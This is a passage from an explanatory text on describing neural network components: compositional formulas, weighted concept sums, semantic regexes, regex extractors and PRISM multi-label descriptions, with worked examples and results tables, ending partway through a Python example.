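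In this example, a picture has 12 pixels and a neuron fires on pixels 1 to 5. To keep the example short, there are only four concepts and the beam holds two formulas instead of ten. In the table, IoU is the hits divided by the union.

| Step | Formula | Pixels it covers | Hits | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | water | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 1 | river | 4, 5, 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
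| 1 | tree | 5, 11, 12 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 1 | blue | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | water OR river | 1 to 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 2 | water AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | water OR tree | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | river OR tree | 4, 5, 8, 11, 12 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

After the first step, the beam contains "water" and "river". The second step combines each with three other concepts, using three operators, and the table shows four of the 18 results. The beam now contains "water OR river" and "water AND NOT blue". In the third step, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers pixels 1 to 5 and pixel 8, so its IoU is 5/6, or 0.83. "Blue" scored zero by itself, but the search could still use it because each step draws new concepts from the full list.

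### Results by formula length

Mu and Andreas tested this on the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept, as in Network Dissection, and rose 68% to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. Even with ten concepts, most of the combined area of formula and neuron was unmatched. Mu and Andreas suggest that the mismatch could be noise, mistakes by the neuron, or concepts missing from the dataset.

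Longer formulas also distinguish neurons better. When each description used one concept, 15 neurons shared the description "pool table", and only 42% of the descriptions belonged to a single neuron. With three concepts, 97% did. This is weaker evidence of specialised neurons than it seems, because there are billions of possible formulas, and even two neurons that differed only by noise would rarely get the same one.

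Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 random neurons. They judged that 40 of the neurons, or 31%, fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88 neurons, 50 had formulas whose concepts are clearly related, such as types of tower. Another 28 detected a visual feature that none of the words refer to. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't annotate. The last 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. A reader has to make these distinctions by eye, because the formula for a rail detector can look like a list of unrelated objects.

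### Word cues in a language-inference network

The language experiment used a network that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas examined the 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer. Their concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, recorded separately for the premise and the hypothesis, and four levels of word overlap between the two. They also added an operator that stands for the five words most similar to a given word. They counted a neuron as firing on a sentence pair when its single activation for that pair was above zero, and kept only neurons that fired on at least 500 of 10,000 pairs.

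Many neurons follow simple cues. One fires mainly when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't, and it pushes the network towards "contradiction". Another fires when the hypothesis mentions eating, sitting or sleeping, and a third when the two sentences share most of their words. Scores kept rising as formulas grew beyond a length of 30, so a formula short enough to read captures only part of what these neurons do.

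The highest IoU among the printed examples, 0.586, belongs to a neuron that Mu and Andreas consider poorly explained. Its formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis contains none of three specific words. Since nearly every premise contains a noun, the formula is true of almost every pair. The IoU of a formula that is always true equals the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so this neuron probably fires on more than half of the pairs. Comparing IoU between neurons is therefore risky unless they fire equally often, as they do under Network Dissection's threshold.

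### Model errors and adversarial examples

Mu and Andreas also asked whether a network is more accurate when its well-described neurons fire. For each neuron, they measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that make the neuron fire. Higher IoUs went with higher accuracy in the scene network (a correlation of 0.31, using ten-concept formulas) but with lower accuracy in the language network (−0.60, using three-concept formulas).

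The difference comes from the concept lists. Objects and scenes are relevant to recognising a place, but single words are a poor basis for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that a few words describe well is probably relying on a shortcut. A high score therefore shows that the description fits, but judging whether the neuron's behaviour is desirable requires reading the concepts in the description.

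Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to find ways to make the networks answer wrongly. One neuron fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", which is common in contradictions. The network correctly answers that "The ladies are cooking" follows from the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the right answer became "neither", but the network answered "contradiction".

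In the scene network, a neuron for water that isn't blue supports the answer "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in this network and several others. Another neuron, which supports "clean room", also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made ResNet-18 answer "clean room", but this didn't work on the other networks. Mu and Andreas made these examples by hand, so they show that the formulas can guide such attacks but not how often an attack would succeed.

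### Formulas for several activation ranges

These formulas for images describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, and then searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range.

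One search took more than an hour, so running five per neuron would have been slow. They sped up the search by estimating the highest IoU each formula could have, based on the sizes and positions of its concepts' areas, and calculating the exact IoU only for promising candidates. This cut the average number of exact calculations from 39,656 to 129 and reduced the time for one search to under two minutes.

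At low activations, the formulas were mostly meaningless. In ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were unions of colours or very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37% in the second range and at most 1% in the top three. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks, so they regard it as the default result for activations that follow no concept.

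| Activation range | Average IoU | Default formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative formulas thus have the highest scores, probably for the same reason as the noun formula in the language network. The lowest range and a union of common colours each cover many pixels, so they overlap a great deal whatever the neuron does.

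DenseNet, another image network, showed a different pattern because its activations can be negative. Its values near zero fall in the middle range, where 95% of the formulas were defaults. "Low" in these results therefore means close to zero rather than negative.

Above the default ranges, La Rosa and colleagues often saw formulas become more specific as activations rose. Weaker activations matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, often around the object that caused the strongest activations. One neuron responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over all five ranges and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found in the top range. They stress that such judgements are subjective.

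Weaker activations also affect the network's output. Masking any one of the upper four ranges changed 11.6% to 13.8% of the predictions, about the same as masking the top 0.5% of activations (12.9%). Masking the lowest range still changed 9.7%, so activations can affect predictions even when no formula describes them.

### A search that guarantees the best formula

Beam search can discard a concept that would have been useful later. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 10 pixels that are both white and part of a table, and the pictures contain 200 white pixels and 150 table pixels. "White AND table" would match the neuron perfectly, but "white" alone has an IoU of 0.05 and "table" alone has 0.07. If enough other concepts score higher to fill the beam, the search drops both in the first step and never combines them.

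*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a way to rule out most formulas without scoring them. The method counts each concept's hits and false alarms, separating pixels with one annotation from pixels with several. If each pixel has only one annotation, the counts for a combination can be calculated exactly, because OR adds the two concepts' counts and AND matches no pixels. If pixels have several, the concepts' counts give lower and upper limits on the combination's counts.

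For example, suppose a neuron fires on 10 pixels and is silent on 30, and every pixel has several annotations. Concept A covers 6 of the 10 pixels and concept B covers 7, so "A AND B" covers between 3 and 6 of them. On the other 30 pixels, A has 4 false alarms and B has 8, so "A AND B" has between 0 and 4. Its IoU is the number of hits divided by the sum of 10 and the number of false alarms, so it lies between 3/14 and 6/10, or 0.21 and 0.60.

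The search calculates similar limits for every formula it could make by adding concepts to "A AND B". If all the upper limits are below a score that another formula is certain to reach, the search drops "A AND B" and its extensions. Otherwise it continues with the candidate that has the highest upper limit, and it stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best formula found. The guarantee applies to formulas that use each concept once, add concepts one at a time and stay within a maximum length, which was three in the experiments.

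The table shows the average time per neuron for 50 neurons of ResNet-18 on one graphics card. The last column gives the time for a beam search that uses the same limits to skip unpromising formulas. All beam searches in the table kept five formulas per step.

| Annotated dataset | Concepts | Guaranteed search | Plain beam search | Beam search with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlap | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
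| ADE20K | 847, no overlap | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 1,198, frequent overlap | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

The guaranteed search takes about 96 minutes per neuron in the hardest case. Scoring every formula in that case would take about two and a half years at five milliseconds per formula, the time La Rosa and Gilpin assume. Their estimate of 400 million hours is much higher, apparently because they apply the five milliseconds to each comparison of two pixel values rather than to each formula.

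On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from the guaranteed search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Some of these formulas had the same IoU and only connected the concepts differently. Excluding those, beam search failed to find the highest-scoring formula for roughly 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons, respectively. Most of the differences involved AND or AND NOT, as the white table example suggests.

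However, beam search was rarely far from the best result. Where the two searches differed, the guaranteed search raised the average IoU by only 0.002 to 0.004, whereas going from one concept to ten had raised it by 0.04. The choice of search therefore explains little of these descriptions' limited accuracy.

Two formulas can have equal scores even though one is misleading. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such picture. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This formula makes the same predictions on every picture in the dataset but applies the dining room exception only to flowers, where it can be tested against the data.

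### Weighted sums of concepts

Formulas treat every activation as on or off, or as inside or outside a range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that this discards too much information. They switched off each neuron in ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. The neuron affects these images more than average, but there are too few of them to show most of what it does.

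They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum. If P(c | x) is the probability that concept c appears in image x, the predicted activation is

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

One neuron in ResNet-50 responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Suppose its description is "6 × snow + 2 × dog" (the weights are invented). The predicted activation is 5.6 for an image with a 90% probability of snow and a 10% probability of a dog, and 1.9 for an image with a 95% probability of a dog and no snow. A threshold of 4 would count the neuron as inactive on the second image, so the description would leave out dogs.

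The probabilities come either from human annotations or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text. The method first fits a regression similar to Lasso, then builds a shorter sum. At each step, it tests the ten available concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that helps most. It stops at ten concepts, or when another concept would raise the correlation on separate validation images by less than 0.02. This takes about four seconds per neuron, after half an hour of preparation with SigLIP for each image collection.

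To test the descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation to images. A different SigLIP model estimated which of the described concepts appear in images not used in the fitting. They also ran a replacement test, in which a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. For comparison, they included Network Dissection and two methods that describe only the most activating images: MILAN, which generates a short phrase, and CLIP-Dissect, which picks a concept from a list.

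| Description of ResNet-50 neurons | Average number of concepts | Correlation | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | one phrase | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, human annotations | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Weighted sums with SigLIP beat the other methods on all five networks, with average correlations ranging from 0.22 to 0.50. Part of SigLIP's lead over human annotations comes from using a related model for the simulation, since the lead fell by about half when a model from another family was used.

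The weighted sums clearly predict better than single concepts, but they also use four or five times as many concepts. Oikarinen and Weng didn't test logical formulas, so their results don't show whether weights work better than logic. They object that formulas need thresholds and take longer to find, and that five formulas for one neuron, with 15 concepts in total, are hard to understand.

A weighted sum represents AND poorly, as the Othello experiments showed. Its search also tries the highest weights first, which favours concepts that raise the activation over exceptions that lower it. On the replacement test, even the best average score is only 7% of the way from a constant guess to a perfect description. Oikarinen and Weng think a large part of the problem is that many neurons have no simple description.

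### Filler concepts and missing concepts

Adding a concept to a formula can raise its score without helping the reader understand the neuron much. Suppose the formula has I hits and a union of U pixels, and OR adds a concept with h new hits and e new false alarms. The IoU becomes (I + h)/(U + e), because the new hits were already in the union as misses. The score rises whenever h/e is greater than I/U. At Network Dissection's average IoU of 0.059, a concept raises the score even if 94% of the pixels it adds are false alarms.

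Such a concept isn't completely arbitrary, because the neuron fires on only 0.5% of pixels and a 6% hit rate is about eleven times the rate expected by chance. But with more than a thousand concepts to try, some will overlap with the neuron's activity by coincidence, or because they often appear next to the thing it detects. Mu and Andreas also calculated the scores on the same images that guided the search. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can inflate IoU and recommend reporting other measures, such as recall, alongside it.

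Some neurons respond to unrelated things, and a formula that includes them all is more accurate than one that sounds coherent. For one neuron, "igloo" looked like filler in the formula, but the network reacted to an igloo pasted into a corridor image. Pasting a suspicious concept into new images is a better check than judging whether the words belong together. Running the search on an untrained network also helps, because it shows which formulas appear when the network has learned nothing.

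Formulas and weighted sums, like decision trees, depend on the list of concepts they are built from. The search had to approximate "vertical rails" with cradles and buses, and Mu and Andreas caution that failing to find a concept doesn't prove that a neuron ignores it. A longer list doesn't always help. Using SigLIP, Oikarinen and Weng got a correlation of 0.38 with 8,438 concepts chosen from image annotations and common nouns, compared with 0.34 with the 1,000 categories that ResNet-50 was trained on. The 20,000 most common English words gave 0.36, perhaps because they don't include some precise terms.

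Outlining every object in thousands of pictures takes a lot of work, and several methods now avoid it. INVERT, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) describe in *CoSy*, builds formulas without outlines. It scores each formula by how reliably the neuron's activation separates images that fit it from images that don't, so it also needs no threshold. SigLIP replaces human annotation altogether, but its mistakes become part of the description. Oikarinen and Weng consider human annotations more transparent and still recommend them for some purposes.

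A good concept list is hard to compile for language models, as it was for decision trees. The guaranteed search would also be slower, because every sentence has many annotations at once and the limits become too loose to rule much out. Weighted sums might be easier to transfer to language models. Oikarinen and Weng expect their method to work on sparse autoencoder features without changes, but they tested it only on neurons in vision models.

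## Writing descriptions in a structured language

Decision trees, logical formulas and weighted sums all choose from a fixed list of concepts, and nobody has compiled a good list for ordinary text. A structured language has a fixed grammar instead, and the writer can fill its slots with any words. Boggust, Ren and colleagues present one in *Semantic Regexes*. The name comes from regular expressions (regexes), which programmers use to search text for patterns such as four digits in a row. A program can run an ordinary regex by itself, but a semantic regex can also refer to categories such as "colour" or "political title", so a person or a language model has to judge what matches.

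### Symbols, lexemes and fields

The language has three basic elements, called primitives:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches a word in all its grammatical forms. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches anything in a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Primitives written next to each other match a sequence, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes the element before it optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". A context limits a pattern to one topic, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple".

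Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added an element to their language whenever they needed one to describe a common pattern. They stopped when they could describe every feature they had examined. The language has no "not", so unlike a decision tree or a logical formula, it can't express an exception directly.

The invented feature that fires on "p.m." just after a clock time is described as `[:field clock time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. The table shows how changing one part of this description changes its predictions.

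| Description | "8:00 p.m." | "7:30 p.m." | "7:30 a.m." | "the p.m. shift" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real behaviour of the feature | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| `[:field clock time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| `[:symbol 8:00:][:symbol p.m.:]` | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| `[:field clock time:][:field part of the day:]` | fires | fires | fires | silent |
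| `[:field clock time:]?[:symbol p.m.:]` | fires | fires | silent | fires |

The correct description also covers "10:15 p.m.", which the token graph missed. Read strictly, it doesn't cover "9:00 (p.m.)", but inserting `[:symbol (:]?` before "p.m." fixes that.

A sequence also doesn't show which part of the match activates the feature. This sequence matches all of "7:30 p.m.", but the feature fires only on "p.m." On the poster from the first section, a reader who marked both halves of each match would get a precision of 0.5 instead of 1. A worked example in the explainer's prompt has the same problem, because it describes a pattern centred on "the" but its regex also covers the number before it and the amount after it.

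### Prompting the explainer

Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the explainer. It sees the ten passages with the highest activations, each 32 tokens long. Double angle brackets mark the tokens whose activation exceeds 30% of the feature's maximum. The prompt defines the language, gives four worked examples and sets out the following steps:

1. Look at the marked text. Use a symbol for a repeated phrase, a lexeme for its grammatical variants and a field for phrases with related meanings.
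2. Build the most precise pattern possible with the fewest components.
3. If all the passages share a topic that the pattern doesn't already imply, add it as a context.
4. Write a short explanation, then the regex.

Writing the explanation first helped the model follow the syntax. Describing every feature in the GPT-2 small dictionaries would have cost about $65 at the prices of the time.

They compared the results with two existing ways of writing prose labels, using the same explainer. The first, called "token-list prose" below, follows the prompt of Bills and colleagues and shows the explainer five passages as lists of tokens with their activations. The second, called "marked-text prose", follows Paulo and colleagues and shows it 20 passages with marked tokens.

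### Accuracy compared with prose

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose. They tested 100 features per layer from three sets of dictionaries, one for GPT-2 small and two for Google's Gemma-2-2B, on six measures:

- Clarity asks whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Detection and fuzzing ask a model to judge whole passages and marked tokens, as described in the first section.
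- Responsiveness and purity ask a model to rate how well passages fit the description, then check whether the ratings separate activating passages from random ones.
- Faithfulness asks whether the description fits the text that the model writes when the researchers amplify the feature.

The statistical claim is narrower than the conclusion. A non-inferiority test checks whether one method is worse than another by no more than a set margin, here 5%. Semantic regexes passed in five of the 18 combinations of metric and set: clarity for all three sets, detection for GPT-2 small, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma dictionaries. They also beat token-list prose on clarity for all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two of them.

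Marked-text prose has a higher average in 17 of the 18 combinations. Its lead is often small, but it is 0.12 to 0.19 on purity. "On par" is a fair description of the clarity results but generous for the other measures. Clarity tolerates slightly narrow descriptions, while detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity penalise them, so semantic regexes may score lower on those four because they leave out part of what activates a feature. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have lowered the scores, since it had only a short definition of the language and sometimes misread a primitive.

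Boggust and colleagues repeated the test on 520 GPT-2 features, using the larger GPT-4o as both explainer and judge, to see whether a better model would change the results.

| Description | Model | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-list prose | GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Token-list prose | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
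| Marked-text prose | GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Marked-text prose | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Semantic regex | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Semantic regex | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The paper concludes that the choice of model makes no difference to the comparison. That is roughly true for marked-text prose, which stays ahead of semantic regexes. But token-list prose improves a lot with GPT-4o and ends up slightly or clearly ahead of them on every measure except clarity. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison with a newer model. A stronger model might handle an unfamiliar notation better, or it might improve the prose just as much.

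### Length, repeatability and layers

Semantic regexes are shorter than prose descriptions. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for marked-text prose and 55 for token-list prose. For one feature, the regex was `[:symbol 54:]`, while the prose description was a long explanation that "54" indicates a year, a time or another number often associated with events.

Semantic regexes are also more repeatable than prose. Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions for each of five features per layer of GPT-2 small, using a different random sample of activating passages each time. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes, 12.2% for token-list prose and never for marked-text prose. This is partly due to length, since two 139-character sentences will hardly ever match exactly. Most repeated regexes still differed. The language often allows several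 ways to write the same pattern, and it doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit".

Repeatable descriptions make duplicate features easier to find, as token graphs do for neurons. Two Gemma features in different layers both received `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, although their prose labels were worded differently. But a shared description doesn't prove that two features are duplicates. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a label can describe a feature correctly and also fit many others.

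Because the components of a regex can be counted, Boggust and colleagues could also compare layers. They described 1,000 features per layer and found that the average number of components rises in later layers, where fields become more common and lexemes less common. They read this as a sign that later features are more complex. Some of the increase could also come from features that the explainer failed to interpret. For one tangled feature, it wrote a long list of alternatives that included "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then", and such a list counts as many components.

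### A study with 24 readers

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the notation. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and showed each one three semantic regexes and three marked-text prose descriptions, all for different features. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss, so it measured whether a participant could distinguish text that activates the feature from similar text that doesn't.

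On nine of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the prose description. One of these features, a real version of the running example, fires on times followed by "p.m." and has the regex `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Every participant who saw this regex put "p.m." in their phrases. One participant who saw the prose description, which referred to hours in the "p.m." format, took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m."

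Extra detail in the prose descriptions also misled people. For a feature that fires on forms of "expected to", the description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as a near miss that should not activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

Prose descriptions were substantially better for two features, because the regexes were accurate but too brief. One feature fires on days of the week inside full sentences. Its regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly. Participants given the prose description, which mentioned days "indicating specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

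The results are encouraging, but the study is small. Only about six people saw each description in each format. If the two formats were equally good, semantic regexes would still win on at least nine of 12 features about 7% of the time, and the observed nine includes ties. The researchers also chose the features by hand from those with accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study didn't test features that a regex describes badly. They say they wanted qualitative insight rather than another estimate of reliability.

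The comparison was also with the longest of the three formats, so some of the benefit may come from brevity rather than structure. A short prose label such as "'p.m.' after a time" might have worked as well. Nobody in the study worked from activating examples alone, so we don't know whether a reader learns more from a dashboard.

Huang and colleagues had expected readers to need training to use a restricted language. These participants managed with a short explanation and one example, and they asked more questions about the prose descriptions than about the structured ones. But they were all AI experts, and many had probably used ordinary regexes before.

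### Patterns that run without a language model

A program can check an ordinary regex against millions of tokens without asking a language model about each passage. One for the invented feature is

```
\d:\d\d \(?(p\.m\.)
```

Each `\d` matches one digit, and `\(?` matches an optional opening bracket. The parentheses around `p\.m\.` mark the part of the match where the feature should fire. Semantic regexes have no standard way to mark this. The pattern matches "7:30 p.m.", "10:15 p.m." and "9:00 (p.m.)" and excludes "the p.m. shift", but it misses "8 p.m." and "half past seven p.m.". Each such format needs an addition to the pattern, whereas `[:field clock time:]` covers them all.

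Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, fitted ordinary regexes to dictionary features on a larger scale. They wanted to send each question to the language model most likely to answer it well, without first running another neural network. They divided the 16,384 features in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B into 128 families, grouping features that tend to be active in the same documents. A typical family has 115 features.

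For each family, Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read the features' Neuronpedia labels and associated tokens and proposed three extractors. An extractor consists of a regex and a rule for turning its matches in a document into one number, such as the total count or the count per word. For example, `digit_count` uses the pattern `\d` and returns 3 for "Add 17 and 8." A program scored each extractor by comparing its numbers with how often the family's features were active in each of 13,394 documents. Claude then used the scores to propose three more extractors, and the program kept the best of the six.

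Lu and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's τ on 6,641 new documents. This measure takes every pair of documents and checks whether the extractor and the family rank them in the same order. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

| How Claude wrote the regexes | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Without any information about the features | 0.285 |
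| With labels and tokens, but without seeing scores | 0.387 |
| With labels, tokens and scores | 0.471 |

A τ of 0.471 means that about 74% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 64% for a τ of 0.285. Information about the features therefore helps, as does letting the explainer revise its patterns after seeing how they performed.

The regexes written without any such information provide a baseline for the score. Lu and colleagues matched each one to a family afterwards, choosing the pairing with the best average τ on the original documents. These regexes reached a τ of 0.285, probably in part because the documents were mixed and included web pages, mathematics, code and dialogue. Almost any pattern that counts brackets or digits will rank code and mathematics above ordinary prose, and so will many families of features. Longer documents can also contain more matches and more firings.

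These figures are weak evidence of how well a regex could describe a single feature. They are for whole families, and a regex can rank documents well without matching the tokens on which the features fire. The prompt also banned ordinary English content words and allowed only patterns such as symbols, capitals, layout and programming keywords. A regex for a family about cooking would therefore have to match the symbols and layout typical of recipes.

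The patterns were good enough for routing. A router using the 128 extractors had an average accuracy of 76.43%, about the same as the 76.41% for a router using the best neural encoder. Always picking the single best model gave 73.50%. Fitting regexes to individual features, with content words allowed and scores for each token, would tell us more about the format.

### Records with required fields

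Lu and colleagues also had Claude write each extractor as a JSON object, a list of named values that a program can read. Each object had to include the family's number, a name, the regex, the counting rule and any special settings. Because the form is fixed, a program can test thousands of descriptions without anyone interpreting them first.

A record for a single component should also settle the questions that a prose label leaves open. For the invented feature, it could look like this:

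```json
{
  "component": "invented feature",
  "scope": {
    "unit": "token",
    "fires_above": 2,
    "tested_on": "event listings"
  },
  "meanings": [
    {
      "label": "'p.m.' just after a clock time",
      "pattern": "[:field clock time:][:symbol (:]?[:symbol p.m.:]",
      "regex": "\\d:\\d\\d \\(?(p\\.m\\.)",
      "exceptions": ["the p.m. shift", "7:30 a.m."]
    }
  ],
  "confidence": {
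    "test": "poster, 10 tokens, 3 firings",
    "precision": 1.0,
    "recall": 1.0
  }
}
```

The semantic regex is there for readers and the ordinary one for programs (JSON requires the doubled backslashes).

The scope gives the threshold for firing, the kind of text used, and whether the description applies to tokens or to whole passages. This last distinction matters more now that some autoencoders work on longer units. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes features that each have a single activation for a whole 128-token passage. Its prompt tells the explainer to look for a shared topic, style or purpose and not to look for a trigger word. It would be wrong to test such a description on single tokens.

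The exceptions field lists texts that a reader might expect to activate the component but that don't. Gao and colleagues' feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop" needs this field if its label is just "stop". Activating examples don't show exceptions, so an explainer may invent some if the field is compulsory. Every exception should therefore come from running the model on the text, and the list should be empty only if someone looked for exceptions and found none.

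The confidence field should likewise contain a measured score and the name of the test, rather than the explainer's self-rating. In Lu and colleagues' procedure, Claude only proposes patterns, and a separate program scores them. The record above also gives the size of the test, so readers can see that its perfect scores are based on three firings.

Required fields make omissions visible but don't make a description accurate. There seems to be no published test of whether explainers do better filling in such a record than writing a sentence, though one would be easy to run.

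### Several labels for one component

The list of meanings is for components that respond to unrelated things. A semantic regex can join two meanings with "or", as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but Boggust and colleagues found that this doesn't work for features that mix many meanings. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) separate the meanings before describing them.

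The PRISM method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a component's activations, spread evenly over that range. A sentence-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, giving excerpts with similar content nearby vectors, and the K-means algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then writes one label for each group, based on the 20 excerpts in it that activate the component most strongly. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

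To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared the component's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 other texts. The score is the share of pairs, with one text from each set, in which the text written for the label activates the component more, so chance is 0.5. They tested about 60 components per model and compared PRISM with single labels from earlier work.

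| Components | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM gives each neuron five labels. On average, they score no better than a single label from 2023, but PRISM looks much better if only the best of the five counts. Some of that advantage comes from having five attempts. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier single labels. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above that, so its labels do contain real information.

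PRISM brought no improvement on autoencoder features, where all the scores were close to chance. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than autoencoder features, but Paulo and colleagues found the opposite. The scoring method may explain the low scores, because it averages activations over texts of up to 512 tokens, which nearly erases the signal from a feature that fires on only one or two tokens.

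PRISM also measures how many meanings a component has by comparing its five labels with each other. If they are similar, the component probably has one meaning. In a small check, a co-author labelled the groups for six components without seeing PRISM's labels, and the resulting ratings correlated well with the automatic ones. However, labels can also differ because they are bad. For the Llama neurons, the five labels were often hardly more alike than labels from different neurons, and their average score was close to chance.

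The grouping can also produce labels for meanings the component doesn't have. Excerpts that activate the "p.m." feature might fall into groups about concerts, train times and medical appointments. The prompt includes an instruction to concentrate on the marked tokens, but Gemini may still write a different label for each topic. There are always five groups, so a component gets five labels whether it has one meaning or ten.

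Labelling one dictionary of 24,576 features would take five months on a high-end graphics processor, at about nine minutes per component. That would be easier to justify if five labels together covered more of a component's behaviour than one. The scores don't test this, because they measure whether texts that fit a label activate the component, not how many of its activations the labels miss. A direct test would join the five labels with "or" and compare their recall and precision with those of a single label on the same text.

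## Writing programs that predict a component's behaviour

A function in a general programming language such as Python can express a much wider range of rules than a token graph, decision tree or ordinary regex. Like them, it can run on text without a person or a language model to interpret it. It can also count, loop over a whole passage, store information from earlier in the text and call other software, for example to find a word's part of speech. It can return a table of attention weights, so it can describe attention heads. Because its output has the same form as the component's, researchers can replace the component with the function and check whether the model still works.

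This function describes the invented feature that fires on "p.m." just after a clock time:

```python
import re

def predict(tokens):
    activations = []
    for i, token in enumerate(tokens):
        before = tokens[max(0, i - 2):i]
        if before and before[-1] == "(":
            before = before[:-1]          # skip an opening bracket
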